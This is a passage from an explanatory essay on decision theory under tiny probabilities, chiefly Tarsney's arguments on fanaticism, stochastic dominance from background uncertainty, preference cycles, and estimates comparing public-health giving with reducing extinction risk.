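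| Prize | Chance needed for equal expected value | Chance needed to dominate, narrow background | Chance needed to dominate, wide background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 52.6% | 50.03% |
| 20 | 5% | 11.4% | 5.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.16% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 10% | 0.1% |

The two standards nearly agree when the prize is 2, but when it is a million, the gamble needs a chance 1,000 times as high to dominate as it needs to meet the other standard, even in the wide background. Raising the prize further barely lowers the chance needed for dominance.

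This is because a sure unit is enough to reach a target whenever everything else falls short by one unit or less. A gamble with probability p can't raise the chance of reaching any target by more than p, however large its prize. So if p is smaller than the chance of falling just short of some target, the gamble can't dominate the sure unit.

Tarsney gives an example in which an agent is 95 percent confident that the background value lies within 500 lives of zero. An option has an even chance of losing one life and a smaller chance p of saving two. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.25226. If success would save 2,000 lives, the expected-value threshold falls to 0.00025, but the dominance threshold falls only to about 0.003. A distribution with the same 95 percent range but much heavier tails raises the dominance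 threshold to about 0.0095, so heavier tails don't always make dominance easier to achieve.

The probability threshold for outweighing one sure life is roughly 1 divided by the spread of the background uncertainty, which Tarsney measures as the width of the narrowest range that has a 50 percent chance of containing the true value. He thinks a spread of at least a billion lives is safe to assume for an agent that cares about the whole universe. A gamble with less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of success then probably can't dominate, even if it could bring about 10⁵² lives, so the agent may either accept or refuse it.

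Tarsney gives three reasons to expect uncertainty like this. An agent whose uncertainty had thinner tails would have to favor some hypotheses about the value of the universe with extreme confidence over nearly identical ones, without any evidence that distinguishes them. The universe also has no known maximum size. Finally, an agent that gives even a little credence to a heavy-tailed distribution has heavy-tailed uncertainty overall, because that distribution accounts for nearly all the probability at the extremes. These arguments are fairly convincing for a finite universe, but he says much less about an infinite one.

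The arguments from background uncertainty don't apply to an agent that cares only about how many years it lives. Its total can't be less than zero, so a sure extra year raises the lowest total it could end up with, which no gamble that might yield nothing can do. Background uncertainty therefore never requires such an agent to take a long shot. Tarsney suggests that self-interested agents may have heavy-tailed uncertainty too, but this would require the value of a life to have no lower limit.

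It is also strange that an agent's duties should depend on its uncertainty about distant galaxies. If background uncertainty makes a long shot dominate, the agent must choose it, but learning the exact value of everything else would make the safe plan permissible again, whatever that value was. This resembles Wilkinson's Indology objection, but it is less troubling because a requirement disappears rather than a preference reversing.

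### A cycle made of small improvements

An agent that wants to resist long shots altogether needs a stronger rule. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Tarsney argues that no acceptable rule can do everything such an agent wants.

Most discussions compare a sure payoff with a small chance of a large one, but real choices are rarely so simple. A voter's candidate already has some chance of winning without her vote, and her vote raises that chance slightly. If she stays home and watches television for an hour instead, she gets a small benefit whoever wins. Anyone who finds it fanatical to give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a huge one will presumably object as much to giving it up for a tiny increase in an existing chance of a huge one.

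Tarsney therefore defines general anti-fanaticism as the view that there is some improvement large enough, and some probability small enough, that the agent should always prefer making the improvement for certain to shifting that much probability from one outcome to a better one. This has to hold however much better the second outcome is, and however likely it was to begin with. He shows that the view conflicts with three principles:

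- For every outcome, there is a better one.
- If one outcome is better than another, the agent prefers the first for certain to the second for certain.
- Preferences never form a cycle, in which the agent prefers each option to the one before and then prefers the first to the last.

Suppose an agent always prefers an extra happy year for certain to a one-in-a-million shift in probability. It starts with 1,000,001 happy years for certain. There are a million equally likely cases, and the agent is offered a million trades. Each trade adds one year in every case but takes away 1,000,001 years in a single case, a different one each time. The agent accepts every trade. In every case it has then gained a million years and lost 1,000,001, so it ends with a million years for certain, one fewer than it started with.

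The same construction with three cases fits in a small table:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the agent prefers each row to the one above, it goes round in a circle, because it must also prefer the first row to the last. (The 2026 book has a version in which the last prospect is identical to the first.)

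Tarsney considers the ban on cycles the easiest of the three principles to give up, though still a serious loss. If the agent ignores only shifts below one in 10¹⁵, the cycle has at least 10¹⁵ steps, so it would be hard to exploit. But the agent's preferences are still inconsistent, even if the series of trades needed to make it lose money is impractically long.

The result also affects agents with a ceiling on utility. Suppose x units have utility x / (x + 1,000), so no amount is worth more than 1. If the agent would otherwise have nothing, a sure 100 units are worth about 0.09, far more than a one-in-a-million chance of any prize. Now suppose the agent will have 10 billion units, except for a one-in-a-million risk of having nothing. Adding 100 units to both outcomes raises its expected utility by only about 0.00000009, because it will almost certainly be close to the ceiling already. Removing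 the risk raises it by about 0.000001, eleven times as much. The agent would therefore give up the sure 100 units to remove a one-in-a-million risk.

Ignoring the best and worst outcomes up to a probability threshold doesn't help with such shifts either, because the agent still counts an increase from 50 to 50.0001 percent in full. Tarsney describes a rule that does ignore this increase, under which the agent compares two options percentile by percentile and disregards any advantage that covers only a tiny share of the percentiles. But this is the kind of rule that leads to the cycle.

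### What the 2026 book permits

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney combines this result with the argument that fanatical agents can be led into sure losses, as Lin was with her St. Petersburg tickets. He concludes that full fanaticism and general anti-fanaticism are both irrational, but that a wide range of attitudes between them is rationally permissible.

An agent may have any ceiling on its utility, provided that better outcomes always have higher utility. It may also have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. Such preferences violate the first von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom.

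Incomplete preferences also seem to expose an agent to losses. Suppose it has no preference between the long shot and the safe plan, whether the safe plan yields 100 units or 101. It could turn down 101 units to keep the long shot, then swap the long shot for 100. Neither choice would go against its preferences, but it would end up with 100 units when it could have had 101.

Tarsney's solution is to treat preferences as intentions about future choices. A rational agent must not intend to follow a plan when another available plan dominates it. If the agent turns down 101 units, it must therefore intend not to accept 100 later. Its earlier choice fills a gap in its preferences. Similarly, the agent in the cycle of trades can accept nearly all the trades but must refuse the last one, which would leave it with less than it had at the start.

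This works only if the agent doesn't change its mind, which Tarsney thinks it may do. It also lets past choices influence present ones, although he doubts that an agent must stick to old plans when it now prefers something else. He answers that if the agent has no settled preference, the old plan doesn't override one.

The permitted range extends further toward maximizing expected value than toward anti-fanaticism. An agent can rank any finite set of prospects exactly by expected value. It can even intend to maximize expected value in general, as long as it would stop somewhere when faced with a St. Petersburg-type game. But any rule that satisfies general anti-fanaticism fails on some finite set of prospects.

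On this view, the agent that stakes everything on a one-in-a-million chance of a billion years may be perfectly rational, and so may one that prefers 100 years for certain. The book doesn't say which of them has better judgment. Tarsney admits that some people will find this too permissive.

### The case for fanaticism, and for moderation

The argument for fanaticism that Tarsney finds most compelling starts from the interests of individuals. Suppose two prospects give every possible person the same chance of each kind of life and the same chance of never existing. If individuals are what matters, the two prospects seem equally good.

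Take any sure outcome, such as a happy world, and a much worse world. Divide the possibilities into a million equally likely cases. In each case, add enough happy people to the worse world to make it better than the happy world, using a different group of people each time. This prospect is better than the sure outcome in every case.

The next step is to rearrange the groups so that they all exist in case 1 and none exist in the other cases. Everyone still has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, so the new prospect should be as good as the old one. But it now gives a one-in-a-million chance of a vast happy population and otherwise only the worse world. If it is better than the sure outcome, fanaticism follows.

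Tarsney gives two reasons to resist. The premises contradict one another when a prospect can have infinitely many outcomes. He also describes a case in which they seem wrong even though the outcomes are finite. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two designs for a spaceship. Two theories of physics are equally likely:

- If the first is true, only design 1 will work, and the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations.
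- If the second is true, only design 2 will work, and humanity is probably alone.

Each person has the same chances with either design. Yet it seems reasonable to choose design 2, because intelligent life will then almost certainly survive somewhere, while with design 1 there is about an even chance that it will disappear from the universe. Someone who cares about this difference isn't neglecting anyone's interests, but does care about how those interests combine. The example doesn't refute a person who insists that only individual chances matter, but it shows that they must give up this reason for choosing design 2.

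The argument is even weaker for an agent concerned only with its own life. We could replace people with moments of that life, but moments have no interests, so the agent isn't unfair to them if it puts all its good moments into one improbable case.

Other defenders have tried to show that fanaticism can survive the infinite cases. Tarsney reports that Zachary Goodsell (2024) constructs a consistent decision theory with unbounded utility. It keeps many of the main principles of expected utility theory but gives up the version of independence that covers infinitely many outcomes. This corrects the claim that unbounded utility is simply incoherent, but agents like Lin can still lose money. Kacper Kowalczyk also defends fanaticism or something close to it, but according to Tarsney, he shows that arguments related to the one about individuals run into the same infinite contradictions. In *Egyptology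 and Fanaticism* (2024), Wilkinson defends the premises of his argument about the distant past against Russell's objections.

Tarsney thinks the fanatic's best reply is to accept the losses. If sound moral principles lead to fanatical preferences, then a vulnerability that appears only in infinite cases may be bad luck rather than irrationality, as Arntzenius and colleagues said of Eve. Tarsney finds this reply respectable but isn't convinced of the principles.

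Jacob Barrett defends moderation, the common-sense view that a tiny chance of a huge payoff shouldn't always outweigh a sure benefit. Bottomley and Williamson (2025) note that an opponent of fanaticism can answer the argument from the devil's trades by accepting timidity. Frank Hong (2025) also seeks to avoid fanaticism, and had earlier explored a decision theory based on what an agent knows. On this theory, if Paul knows that the coin won't land heads a hundred times in a row, he needn't count the prize for that outcome. This gives a reason to ignore some small probabilities without relying on an arbitrary threshold, but it requires us to say when someone knows that an improbable event won't happen.

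Tarsney's cycle doesn't refute moderation of this kind. A moderate agent can refuse the original long shot, however large the prize, and still have consistent preferences, for instance by having a low ceiling on utility. Its preferences become inconsistent only if it also ignores every small shift in probability between outcomes that are already fairly likely.

### Spending money to do good

Tarsney then asks what this means for someone with money to give away. He assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally and that the value of the world is the sum of the values of individual lives.

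The safe option is public health. In January 2025 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its most cost-effective programme, which gives vitamin A supplements, saves a life for about $3,500. The long shot is to reduce the risk of human extinction. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), the median expert put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate predictions, put it at 1 percent.

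The low-end calculation goes as follows:

- Take the 1 percent figure and suppose that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it, or 0.1 percent.
- Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimate that $250 billion could reduce the risk from biotechnology by at least 1 percent of its present size. That is a reduction of one in 100,000.
- If every dollar helps equally, each one lowers the chance of extinction by about 4 in 10¹⁷.
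- If 10 billion people live in each century for the next billion years, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, so each dollar saves about 4 lives in expectation.

A donation of $3,500 would then save 14,000 lives in expectation instead of one.

But the last step assumes that people who survive this century will go on surviving. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that if each later century brings a substantial risk, humanity probably won't last anywhere near a billion years. The population might also stay far below what the Earth could support.

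Someone who maximizes expected value can reply that even a tiny chance of the optimistic story being true is enough. Nick Bostrom estimated that a civilization spread across the stars could support 10⁵² lives. A one-in-a-billion-billion chance of that is worth 10³⁴ lives in expectation, far more than the original 10¹⁷. Tarsney acknowledges that this reply is itself fanatical. A person who doubts that tiny probabilities deserve so much weight has no reason to accept it.

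Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty compares the chance of success with a threshold, and once the payoff is large enough, its exact size no longer matters. Benjamin Todd (2017) gives a more optimistic estimate, in which $100 billion lowers the total risk of extinction by one percentage point. Tarsney also allows for only a one-in-a-hundred chance that humanity achieves most of its potential if it survives this century.

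| | Low-end estimate | Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk per dollar | 4 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10¹³ |
| Reduction for $3,500 | 1.4 in 10¹³ | 3.5 in 10¹⁰ |
| Chance of also securing a vast future | 1.4 in 10¹⁵ | 3.5 in 10¹² |

Tarsney's threshold for outweighing one sure life falls between the two figures in the last row. He thinks the long shot probably dominates, because even 1 percent confidence in an estimate like Todd's would be enough. If he is right, nearly every decision theory would recommend the long shot, including those designed to avoid fanaticism.

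This conclusion depends heavily on counting animals. The threshold is so low because nobody knows how many animals have lived or whether their lives were good, and Tarsney counts an average vertebrate as worth at least one ten-thousandth of a human. If the agent counts only humans, Tarsney's lower limit for the spread is in the billions of lives. The threshold is then about one in a billion, and even Todd's estimate is nearly 300 times too small to meet it. A donor who gives no weight to animals could therefore choose the vitamin supplements without choosing a dominated option.

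Even with the lower threshold, the argument sometimes permits an agent to refuse an improbable plan with a very large payoff. There is always a minute chance that someone carries a new disease that could wipe out humanity. Maximizing expected value might require that person never to eat in a restaurant again and to wear full protective equipment at work. Tarsney thinks the chance of preventing extinction this way is probably too small, relative to the sacrifice, for staying at home to dominate.

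### Agents that can't estimate the odds

Tarsney's book is about ideal agents, which have no cognitive limitations and can give every outcome a precise probability. The donor's choice depends on whether a probability is nearer to 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁵, and nobody can tell which. An agent would need about 10¹⁵ comparable cases to check by experience whether events it gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ happen that often.

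Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen discuss this kind of agent in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020). Even everyday choices may have enormous effects on the distant future, but we usually have no idea what those effects will be. A rational agent that had to work them out before acting might never act, or might spend all its time deliberating. They therefore distinguish substantive rationality, which concerns whether the agent chose the right option, from procedural rationality, which concerns whether it decided in a sensible way, given its abilities and the time and effort deliberation takes. Following a simple rule that leaves out far-off consequences can be procedurally rational, even if those consequences matter more than anything the rule includes.

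This suggests that when probabilities are too small to estimate, we should ask which procedure would serve the agent well. Suppose the agent considers 10,000 worthless proposals and overestimates the odds of 1 percent of them so much that those 100 look excellent. If it always funds the proposal with the highest estimated expected value, it will choose the one it has misjudged most badly. An agent that declines to act on such guesses avoids this mistake and saves the effort of calculating them.

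This differs from ignoring every probability below a threshold, because it depends on whether the agent can estimate the probability, not on how small it is. Geologists can use past impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so a procedure that ignored this risk because it was small would discard useful information.

The defence has limits. Many dangers that are individually hard to estimate can add up to a serious one, so an agent that never considers any of them may have a bad procedure. And if a long shot really dominates the alternatives, an agent that passes it over because it can't estimate the odds has chosen the worse option, even though it decided sensibly.
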